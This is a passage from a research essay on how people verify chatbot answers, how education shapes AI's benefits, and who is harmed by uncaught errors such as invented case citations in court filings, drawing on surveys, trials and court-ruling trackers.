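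*Refusing the Impossible* found that stronger models hedge more often, which works against this trend because readers respond to hedges even when they don't know the subject. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence dropped significantly when explanations began with "I am not sure", whichever model had written them.

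## Who checks answers against other sources

People who can't tell whether an answer is true can still look it up, but the same check is far harder for some people than for others.

### The price of a check

Checking AI answers against other sources takes time. The postgraduates who compared chatbot claims with academic papers for *HalluHard* took about five minutes per claim, and they were used to reading papers. In a survey of 1,000 British decision-makers reported by Onrec, respondents estimated that they spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. In another survey, reported by HR Dive, nearly half of respondents said that correcting AI output took about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it took longer. Both surveys rely on estimates from memory and combine checking with correction. Even so, they suggest that checking takes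 a lot of time for people who do it at a desk during paid hours.

Knowing where to look can matter more than having time. If the woman with the court papers didn't think to check her summons, she might spend an evening on law firms' websites, find pages about state courts, and wrongly conclude that the thirty-day deadline was correct.

Language can also make checking harder. A Polish-speaking tenant in London can ask a chatbot about her notice period in Polish and get a fluent answer, but the law is in English, so she still faces a language barrier when she tries to check it. Some sources also charge for access, and an adviser may only be available during her working hours. Someone with a lawyer in the family can get the same check by sending a text message.

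People checking an AI's answer can also find it hard to know when to stop. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on what she calls the "verification burden". People usually know when something they are making is finished, but when they check an AI's work, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. An answer with ten claims may have only one that matters, and picking it out takes some understanding of the subject.

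### When checking pays

A simple rule weighs this price against the benefit:

**Check when: chance that the answer is wrong × loss the check would avoid > cost of the check**

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a tax credit are wrong one time in twenty, and acting on a wrong answer costs $200. Checking an answer then saves $10 on average. An office worker who earns $30 an hour and knows the tax authority's website can find the right page in ten minutes. That costs her $5, so checking is worth it. A care worker who earns $15 an hour and has never used the site needs an hour, which costs him $15, more than the check saves on average.

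Over twenty such questions, the office worker spends $100 on checks and avoids the error. The care worker spends nothing on checks and loses $200 on average, which is less than the $300 that checking would have cost him. He makes the right choice every time but ends up $100 worse off than she does. Being in a hurry also raises the cost of checking. If his shift starts in ten minutes, the cost of an hour's checking includes whatever he would lose by being late.

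Under this rule, poorer or less educated people should not always check less. If both workers needed an hour to check, the office worker would have more reason to skip it, because her hour is worth more. And if losing $200 would make the care worker late with his rent and cost him another $200 in fees, the check would be worth $20 to him, and he should do it. Schooling probably shortens the time a check takes, higher pay makes each minute worth more, and a good fallback reduces the loss. Which of these effects outweighs the others will vary from one question to the next.

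Knowing the subject also makes checking more worthwhile, because it tells people which answers to check. The nurse doubted 17 of 100 answers about medicines, and 8 of those were false. Her brother doubted 53 to find the same 8. If a wrong answer is four times as bad for each of them as the trouble of looking one up, checking is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of the doubted answers are false. About 47% of the answers she doubted were false, compared with 15% of his. If both follow this rule, she checks her doubts and catches eight errors, while he checks nothing and catches none, even though checking is equally troublesome and errors are equally harmful for both.

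More accurate chatbots give everyone less reason to check. If checking an answer is a twentieth as bad for someone as acting on a wrong one, she should check every answer when 10% are wrong and none when 1% are. With the more accurate chatbot, she acts on one wrong answer for every hundred she gets, whereas before she acted on none. She is still better off, because a hundred checks would have been five times as bad as that one error.

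All this assumes that people know how often the chatbot is wrong, and few do. Someone who takes fluent prose as a sign of accuracy will underestimate the chance of error and skip checks that were worth making. An observer could not tell this person apart from the care worker.

### Checking inside the chat

For its *AI Fluency Index*, published in February, Anthropic (2026) had a Claude model mark which of eleven behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 real conversations with Claude. The conversations came from one week in January, and all had several exchanges. The behaviours included clarifying the goal, giving examples, checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning.

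Users questioned Claude's reasoning in roughly 16% of conversations, an estimate calculated from published figures. In about 86% of conversations, people built on Claude's earlier replies instead of settling for the first one. They were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to question its reasoning, a difference that Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives as 14.7 percentage points. Together, these two figures imply that people questioned the reasoning in about 18% of the conversations where they built on earlier replies and 3% of the others.

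Checking facts seems to have been the least common of the eleven behaviours in ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026), which lists it last in what appears to be order of frequency.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or some other finished piece of work. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Both rates were low to begin with, so questioning fell by about a fifth, and fact-checking must have fallen by more. But these users took more care over their instructions, and were 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

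Anthropic offers several explanations. A polished document may look finished. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. People may also have tested the program or shown the draft to a colleague, which the chat would not record.

That last possibility limits what the index can show about cross-checking, which happens outside the conversation. A user who reads a date, confirms it on the court's website and never comes back leaves the same record as one who believed it without checking. The index also has no data on users' education, so it can't show which groups check more. Anthropic adds that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

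An outside source can be wrong. ThePrint misreported a drop of 3.1 points as a share of 3.1% in its headline. A reader who used that article to check a chatbot's correct summary of the index would have replaced a true statement with a false one.

### Clicking through to the source

Browsing records come closer to showing whether people leave an answer to check it. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI-written summary above the results. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary.

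Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew researchers who found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. People who saw any summaries saw about 24 in the month studied, so at this rate they would follow a cited source about once every four months.

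The comparison between 8% and 15% is limited because Google doesn't add summaries at random. It may add them to searches that a sentence or two can answer. Many of the answers probably weren't worth checking either, since a mistake about an actor's age does little harm. But people clicked any link in at most about 9% of visits with a summary, and some of those clicks must have been to pages they wanted anyway. Unless many people came back to the question later, most summaries went unchecked.

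Following the link in an AI summary doesn't always show whether the summary is correct. *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them*, in The Conway Daily Sun, reports the results of an assessment of Google's summaries that Oumi, a company that tests AI, did for *The New York Times*. The summaries were accurate in 91% of 4,326 searches, but in 56% of cases the cited source did not support the summary, up from 37% a year earlier. Someone who clicks will therefore often find no confirmation of a correct answer and need to look for a second source, which takes longer.

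The Pew figures combine all users, so they show that clicking through is rare, but not whether graduates do it more than people who left school early.

### What workers say they do

The largest survey on the subject covers behaviour at work. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25 (Desmarais, 2025). According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. This figure includes anyone who has ever done so, even people who check everything important but left a birthday message unchecked.

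In October 2026, *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar, claimed that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. Workers reported far more checking in other surveys from 2026. The law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned the one closest in date, on 1 September, and The Conway Daily Sun published its results. About two thirds of respondents said they always or usually verify an AI answer before acting on it, so the survey doesn't support "barely any", whether or not the TechRadar headline was based on it.

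Companies have run several similar surveys. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey by Resume Now, which sells software for writing CVs. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey by the website Omni Calculator. Deloitte, a consulting firm, cites a figure for executives.

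| Reported by | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne Business School | Employees in 47 countries | 66% have used AI output without evaluating it |
| Trade and Industry Development | Over 1,000 employed US adults | 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it |
| The Conway Daily Sun | 500 US workers who use AI | 35% always verify, 33% usually, 26% sometimes, 6% rarely or never |
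| Deloitte | Executives | Half regularly verify AI output when making decisions |
| Allwork.Space | Over 400 US engineers and engineering students | Nearly nine in ten verify before relying on it |

In the two general surveys of American workers, similar shares of respondents (35% and 32%) put themselves in the groups that check only now and then. The firms behind such surveys often sell advice or tools that look more useful if people are careless with AI, so their headlines are less trustworthy than their tables.

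None of these figures separates people by schooling, income or age. The closest measure is occupation, and people in higher-status jobs don't reliably check more. Engineers report the most checking, but only half of executives check regularly. A survey described in Peck (2026), *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, found executives twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. Engineers may check more partly because their answers are easier to check. An engineer can redo a calculation in a minute or two, while an executive who asks whether to enter a new market has no manual to consult. Executives may also count on their staff to catch mistakes.

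The Kolmogorov survey also provides a rough test of the rule about when checking is worthwhile. It included 113 people who used AI for legal, financial or compliance questions, where a wrong answer should do more harm, so they should check more often. However, 36% of them always verified answers, almost the same as the 35% of all respondents. Errors had already hurt them more often, since 43% said a wrong answer had cost them something, while 30% of the whole sample said one had caused a problem at work. Perhaps they underestimate the risk. But checking also gets more expensive as the stakes rise, because confirming a point of law may take a lawyer.

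### Where people's accounts and their behaviour part ways

Two thirds of workers say they usually or always verify AI answers, yet users questioned Claude's reasoning in about one conversation in six, and Pew found that people followed a search summary's sources in one visit in a hundred. The workers' reports may still be accurate, because they were answering about their jobs, where mistakes matter more than in a casual search. Neither the chat records nor the Pew figures would include checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a colleague.

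The Kolmogorov survey itself provides better grounds for doubt. Of the 173 people who said they always verify, 40% admitted to having gone ahead with an answer they suspected was wrong, compared with 42% of respondents overall. The people who always verify also reported problems from wrong answers about as often as everyone else (32% compared with 30%). With so few people, the survey could have missed a real benefit of several percentage points, and people who check may notice more of the problems they have. Still, some people who say they always verify clearly don't.

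Surveys can also understate overreliance on AI, because people can't report errors they never discovered. SurveyMonkey (2026), summarising a poll it ran with the broadcaster CNBC, says that workers who use AI "show no signs of overreliance". But when researchers at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, gave people confident wrong answers from an AI, 73% accepted them, according to The Conway Daily Sun. The three experiments involved 1,372 people. Mistakes in a laboratory have no consequences for participants, however, so the experiments probably make people look less careful than they are with a tax return.

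### What counts as a check

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "verify", which covers anything from rereading an answer to redoing the whole task. In the Omni Calculator survey, 52% of engineers said they checked with a quick manual calculation and 29% compared the result with textbooks or manuals. Both methods can expose a wrong number, so they suit engineers, whose answers are often numerical. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that workers used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged, and 66% either unchanged or with minor revisions. But revising an output doesn't show that someone checked its facts, since a person can improve every sentence of a letter and leave the wrong date in it.

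*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* gives the most detailed account of what people do. It asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify confabulations, and classed 46% of their 96 usable comments as describing some form of verification. The rest described judging the answer itself, for example by noticing that it was illogical or too general. Of the verification comments, 70% mentioned another source, such as the lecturer's slides or a textbook, or running the code, and 30% described going back to the same chatbot. So only about a third of all the comments described cross-checking, although the students had the slides and the textbook to hand.

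Those who went back to the chatbot asked it the same question again, or asked it to elaborate, name its source or say how confident it was. One student explained that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. That reasoning is sound, and repeating a question is an easy way to expose some errors, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the model is right. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong deadline 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and a user asks twice in separate conversations, the answers will differ 32% of the time, which should prompt the user to check another source. They will agree on the wrong date 64% of the time and on the right date only 4%, so a user who trusts matching answers would be wrong in 16 out of 17 such cases.

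Asking for a source is more useful, provided the user then opens it. One student asked a chatbot for the sources of some information, and it "sent me fake ones that don't exist". The student found out because looking up papers is routine at a university.

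## Whether AI narrows or widens gaps between people

A person who misses most of a chatbot's errors may still gain more from it than an expert who catches them, because they have more room to improve. Someone who struggles with business letters benefits more from a machine that writes good ones than someone who already writes them well. If most uses of AI worked like this, unequal skill at checking would matter much less. The evidence that less skilled people gain more is good for some kinds of work and poor for others, and people who don't use AI miss these gains.

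### Who uses it

Use of generative AI is still very unequal across education levels. In the EU in 2025, 49.0% of people aged 16 to 74 with a degree or similar qualification had used it in the previous three months, compared with 25.7% of those with a medium level of education (roughly, those who had finished secondary school) and 22.3% of those with less.

Every new technology starts out unequal, so the useful comparison is with an earlier one at the same stage. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, made that comparison country by country with figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Watanabe took the share of all adults in a country who used generative AI in 2025 and found the year in which internet use there was closest to that share. If the two were within five percentage points, Watanabe compared the gaps between people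 with high and low education. Hungary and Portugal show how this works, and how the result can depend on the measure:

| | Everyone | Low education | High education | Difference in points | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, internet, 2004 | 27.7% | 12.5% | 68.0% | 55.5 | 5.4 |
| Hungary, generative AI, 2025 | 29.6% | 21.9% | 45.1% | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Portugal, internet, 2007 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 89.5% | 65.6 | 3.7 |
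| Portugal, generative AI, 2025 | 38.7% | 14.6% | 63.4% | 48.8 | 4.3 |

In Hungary the AI gap is smaller than the internet gap, both in percentage points and as a ratio. In Portugal it is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Sixteen of 35 countries had a close enough match. The AI gap was smaller in points in 15 of them and as a ratio in 13. The median gap among these countries was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

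The ratio result is fragile. In five of the countries, the matching year was also the first year with usable internet figures, so an earlier year might have matched better. Without those five, the ratio was smaller in 9 of 11 countries, which could be due to chance. Ratios are also unstable when very few people in the lower group use a technology, as in Romania, where only 1.7% of people with low education were online in 2006.

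The difference in points remained in every check, but some checks made it much smaller. Graduates are a larger part of Europe's population now than in the mid-2000s, so they don't need to use a technology as heavily for overall use to reach, say, 35%, and the gap at that level comes out smaller. Two checks that allowed for this covered only seven or eight countries, and they cut the median improvement from about 28 points to 10 or 11. The comparison also leaves out Germany, France, Sweden and most other countries that went online early, because internet use there was already above today's AI use when the records began. Watanabe expected the gap to be smaller, and worked from a plan that nobody else can inspect.

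User counts also don't show what people use AI for. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and asked the 1,533 who had used a chatbot in the past year how often they did so for each of six purposes. People with some AI training, from a course or online tutorials, used chatbots more often than those without to learn, produce documents and find ideas. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked up facts or chatted for fun. Graduates devoted 60% of their chatbot activities to work or study, compared with 44% for everyone else. Users over 65 turned to chatbots for facts more than younger users did, although they rated their own ability to recognise errors lowest.

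The sample doesn't represent the Italian population well. People chose to take part after seeing the survey in newspapers, on social media or in messages from friends, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that this makes their findings conservative, since even these educated people knew little about AI. That is reasonable for the general level of knowledge, but it doesn't address the finding on training, because someone who watches tutorials about chatbots probably already planned to use them for work. The survey also measured how often people used chatbots for a purpose, not how well they used them, and someone who studies with a chatbot every week may still believe its false claims.

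Research on internet use found that disadvantaged people leaned more towards entertainment than advantaged people did. Early AI use showed the opposite pattern between countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from 2024 and found that schoolwork took a larger share in poorer countries and leisure a larger share in richer ones. But early users in a poor country may be among its better-off people, so this does not show how use differs between education groups within a country.

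### Trials where weaker workers gained most

Evidence that AI can narrow gaps comes from studies comparing workers who had AI with workers who didn't. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished faster and produced better work, and people who had done worse beforehand improved most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. In a third study, of 758 management consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by 17%.

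Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* and note that firms hire people with similar qualifications for similar jobs, so the "weaker" workers in such studies are weak only compared with their colleagues. Even the least able writers in Noy and Zhang's study had been to college. Lichtinger adds in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments give everyone the same task, so they provide little evidence about inequality between occupations, or between juniors and seniors who do different work.

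### One task, two levels of schooling

Cruces and colleagues designed an experiment to compare people with different amounts of education. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The lower-education group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course, and the higher-education group had completed more. Each person read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report with a chart and a table, then write back with a solution. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

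The scores below are in standard deviations, with the average for lower-education people without AI set at zero.

| | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15 points |
| Found the cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4 points |
| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
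| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

A gap of 0.55 means that the average person in the higher-education group did better than about 71% of the lower-education group, if scores follow a bell curve. With AI, that fell to about 55%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Lower-education people with AI did much better than higher-education people without it. The replies were graded by an AI model, which might have favoured AI-written prose, but two students marked a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and gave very similar scores.

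Once people no longer had the assistant, a clear gap returned. It was somewhat smaller than the gap among people who had never had the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

The chat records show how the gap narrowed. People in both groups sent about three messages, and about two thirds asked the assistant to write the reply. Overall, 64% of those who used it pasted its whole text into their answer, and the lower-education group did so 10 percentage points more often. Higher-education users gave it more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

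Pasting did not hurt scores on the task. Among people who asked for help with most of it, those who spent little time scored as high as those who spent longer, but the faster group averaged 0.07 on the later questions, compared with 0.73 for the slower group. The faster group had submitted good answers they could not explain well, and people in that position are unlikely to notice when an answer is bad.

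The researchers had also loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so nobody could get a less accurate answer by leaving out a fact, as many people did when they described symptoms to chatbots in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues.

Everyone in the AI group also had the same access to it, which is not true outside the laboratory. The Argentine lower-education group had all finished secondary school, so its nearest equivalent in the EU figures is the medium-education group, of whom 25.7% used generative AI, compared with 49.0% of the highly educated. As a rough calculation, if people who use AI gain as much as the Argentines did and everyone else gains nothing, the average gain would be 0.257 × 1.24, or about 0.32, in the lower group and 0.490 × 0.83, or about 0.41, in the higher group. The gap would then grow from 0.55 to 0.64. For AI to narrow the gap, the lower group's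 rate of use would have to exceed about two thirds of the higher group's, and in the EU it is just over half. One task in Argentina is weak evidence about the whole EU, but the calculation shows that AI can narrow the gap among its users while widening it across the population.

Little other evidence compares gains from AI by level of schooling. In *No great equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) tested whether AI narrows gaps between people beyond single occupations, using an experiment with a representative sample of the UK working-age population. But according to Cruces and colleagues, people with more education did no better on the experiment's tasks without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

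### When weaker businesses did worse

In Kenya, AI advice widened a gap between small business owners. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. They gave a random half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which they had instructed to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got standard business guides, which people rarely read. They then asked all the owners about their revenue and profits four times.

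On average the assistant made no detectable difference, but weaker and stronger businesses had opposite results. Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those who had been doing better than the median may have gained over 15%. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the loss among weaker businesses remained statistically significant, but the gain among stronger ones could still have been chance.

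*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds no sign that weaker and stronger owners differed in what they asked or in what the AI advised. It traces the difference in their results to which advice they chose to act on. The 2024 draft had suggested that weaker owners asked about harder problems, but the published version drops that explanation.

The changes owners reported fit this account. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the assistant reported changes that involved discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. The assistant made no significant difference to this share among stronger owners, whose changes tended to be more specific. One stronger owner, who ran an internet café, added a small salon next door and used solar power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues chose this example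 to illustrate the pattern, so it may not be typical.

A discount can easily lose money. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% price cut halves its profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Discounts probably caused the losses, but this is not certain because the researchers randomised the assistant and not the discounts.

This kind of harm can happen even when the AI makes nothing up. "Offer a discount" is ordinary business advice, and an owner who checked it in a textbook would probably find it there. Whether it suits a particular shop depends on its margins, customers and competitors, which only the owner knows. An owner could therefore catch every false statement and still lose money by acting on true ones that don't suit the shop.

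The Kenyan study grouped owners by how their businesses were doing, not by schooling. Of the whole sample, 53% had completed college and only 10% had never started. The weaker owners may have been worse judges of advice, or they may have had less money to carry out the better suggestions, since a salon needs investment, unlike a price cut.

### Skill with AI, not grades

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested whether people who are good at using AI gain the most from it. In their study, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos and classmates but no chatbot. On a test afterward, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the others 48%.

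Students with high "AI interaction competence" gained most from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan define this as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine them over several exchanges. Students with higher grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain significantly more than others. Beginners did especially well if they had high AI interaction competence, and gained much less if they lacked it. This fits Anthropic's finding that people who have used Claude for longer succeed more often.

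This result would be important evidence if it were firmer. Anand and Idan list the skill among the things that students rated for themselves at the start, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour instead, so it is unclear what the score measured. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence, as men's and women's ratings of their web skills did. The score also combines prompting, spotting errors and cross-checking, so the result can't show which of them helped. Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine out of the ChatGPT group, and the test results cover only those who finished. With 179 people, all admitted to the same university, the study could easily miss a real effect of grades, and it could not test the effect of having little education.

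### Using an answer or choosing among answers

The trials suggest that AI narrows gaps between people when they can use its answer as it is, and widens them when they have to choose, judge or adapt it. The Argentines needed one good email, and most could paste it in. When they later had to explain the problem themselves, a clear education gap returned. The Kenyan owners got a list of suggestions of mixed quality, and had to decide which to try and then carry it out. Otis and colleagues wrote in their 2024 draft that such advice cannot simply be "copied and pasted". People in the medical experiment also had to choose, and they picked out the correct conditions from a chatbot's suggestions hardly better than chance.

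Suppose a chatbot gives every shopkeeper the same five ideas, which would change their profits by +15%, +5%, 0%, −5% and −15%. A shopkeeper who recognises the best idea gains 15%. One who picks at random gains nothing on average, and one who picks whatever is easiest to do may lose 15%, even though all three received the same advice.

This explanation is an inference from trials that also differ in country, model and how they define "weaker", among other things. None of them gave the same people both kinds of task. Studies of programmers also fit the explanation poorly. Cruces and colleagues review three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which the less experienced gained more from an AI coding assistant, and a study of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains were mainly among the experienced. Code can be either kind of answer, depending on whether the programmer needs a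 small self-contained piece or has to fit it into a large system, but the review does not show whether this explains the difference.

Whether AI narrows gaps also depends on its answers being right. When people use an answer unchanged, their results move towards the quality of the AI's work, including its mistakes. The woman with the court papers needed only a date, and a correct one would have put her level with someone who had a lawyer. The AI gave her the wrong date, and she was a week late. The trials mostly report average scores, which can rise for every group even while less educated people pass on more of the errors.

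Better models should help with both kinds of task. If the shopkeepers' five ideas instead produced gains of 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 5%, a shopkeeper who picked at random would gain 10% on average, and the best judge's advantage would fall from 15 points to 5 without anyone becoming more skilled. The Kenyan trial ran in 2023, on a model now several generations old, so a repeat today might find a smaller loss among the weaker businesses, or none. The owners would still have to tell the assistant their margins, and realise that it needs this information.

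## Who is harmed when an error goes uncaught

Even where AI improves average results, the same uncaught error can make one person lose an afternoon and another lose a court case. The difference depends largely on fallback, meaning whatever lets a person recover from a mistake. Few researchers have measured this part of the loss identity, so invented figures help show how much it could matter.

### Two invented users

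User A is a graduate with an office job who asks a chatbot something every working day. User B left school early, works shifts and asks one or two questions a week. All the numbers are made up.

| Over one year | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 200 | 80 |
| Error rate | 5% | 7% |
| Wrong answers received | 10 | 5.6 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 3.92 |
| Cost of each missed error | $50 | $150 |
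| **Expected loss** | **$200** | **$588** |

A uses AI more than B, so she receives nearly twice as many wrong answers. She catches a larger share of them, but misses about as many as he does. Use of generative AI rises with education, so better-educated people may well be more exposed to errors in this way. B still loses almost three times as much as A, because he loses three times as much from each missed error. A loses less per error because she can call a colleague who knows the rules, or pay a late fee without falling behind on the rent.

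Changing one thing about B at a time shows which disadvantage matters most:

| Change to user B | B's expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $588 |
| A's catch rate | $336 |
| A's catch rate and A's error rate | $240 |
| A's cost per missed error, but his own skills | $196 |

Giving B all of A's skill would help him less than giving him her fallback. But the result depends entirely on the $150. If a missed error cost B less than about $51, he would lose less than A. That could happen if he mostly asked about recipes, or if the offices he dealt with forgave mistakes. Court records and health surveys give some idea of how much errors harm real people.

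### Invented cases in court filings

Courts keep the best record of uncaught AI errors. People arguing a case cite earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent decisions that look real. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, began a public list of rulings that deal with such material. The list had 2,334 rulings on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

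People without lawyers make up most of the list. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted the list's American entries in October 2025, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted them a year later. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classified a separate British collection, which includes suspected and disputed cases.

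| Count | Entries | People without lawyers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 274 | 58% | 42% |
| US, to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| UK, to October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64% | 18% |

These shares look high compared with the share of cases that people file without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. The comparison is rough, because Charlotin's list also covers defendants and state courts, where the proportions may be quite different.

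Legal training doesn't prevent the mistake, even though lawyers know how to look up a case. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, with the yearly number rising from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Pfefferkorn found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved in the earlier cases were lawyers working alone and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American profession, which explains some of this, but lawyers in them also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and less time to look for one.

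Checking a citation costs more for people without lawyers. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 a query, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*. CourtListener, a free alternative, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in their test set, so a careful person relying on it could mistake a real case for an invented one. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there remarked that checking took only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts have noted that people representing themselves often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. No one seems to have studied whether they can judge the quality of AI legal writing, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

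The number of new entries is falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in adding rulings. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 rulings from before 2026. But Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, looking back on 2025, put the total at about 712. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older rulings since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

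Free models have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models that had each been the default on the free plan. Invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended before the current free models came out, so its results don't rule out that those models caused some of this year's decline.

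### What judges do about it

Judges seem to punish lawyers more heavily than people who represent themselves, although the evidence is thin. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money, including fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. The median sum was $3,000. In New York's state courts, where at least 13 such cases came up in a year, judges gave no large fines to non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

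Charlotin lists 36 rulings from several countries dated between 25 June and 9 July 2025, half involving lawyers and half involving people representing themselves. Courts ordered payment in seven of the lawyers' cases and three of the others, a difference that could be chance. Five of the self-represented people received only a warning. An Alberta court ignored one person's invented citations and ordered no costs, while a Florida court made a man who was suing Tesla apologise and pay $921.

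A warning is a fallback that, unlike savings, doesn't depend on income, but it usually works only once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) describes a federal judge in Michigan who told a self-represented defendant in August 2025 to verify his citations, then ordered him to pay $2,900 when misleading filings continued. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that a married couple in California had to pay the other side's legal fees for a whole appeal, in an amount the trial court had not yet set.

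Litigants who are spared a fine can still lose their cases. In Charlotin's two weeks, an Australian employment tribunal dismissed a self-represented worker's application, an American bankruptcy court dismissed a case, and a Melbourne court ruled against a litigant whose AI material, the judge observed, risked damaging their own case. These people might have lost anyway, and we can't tell from a list of bad filings how many would have won with good ones.

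### Whether AI-drafted lawsuits fail more often

Cohen-Sasson offers a better comparison because it includes cases in which no judge objected to anything. The analysis covered 12,842 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) filed by people without lawyers in civil rights and certain other federal cases. A program flagged those that read like AI writing, based on how even the sentence lengths were, how varied the vocabulary was and how frequently words that chatbots use often appeared. Among complaints written since ChatGPT's release without a standard court form, the flagged ones had 37% more legal citations for their length.

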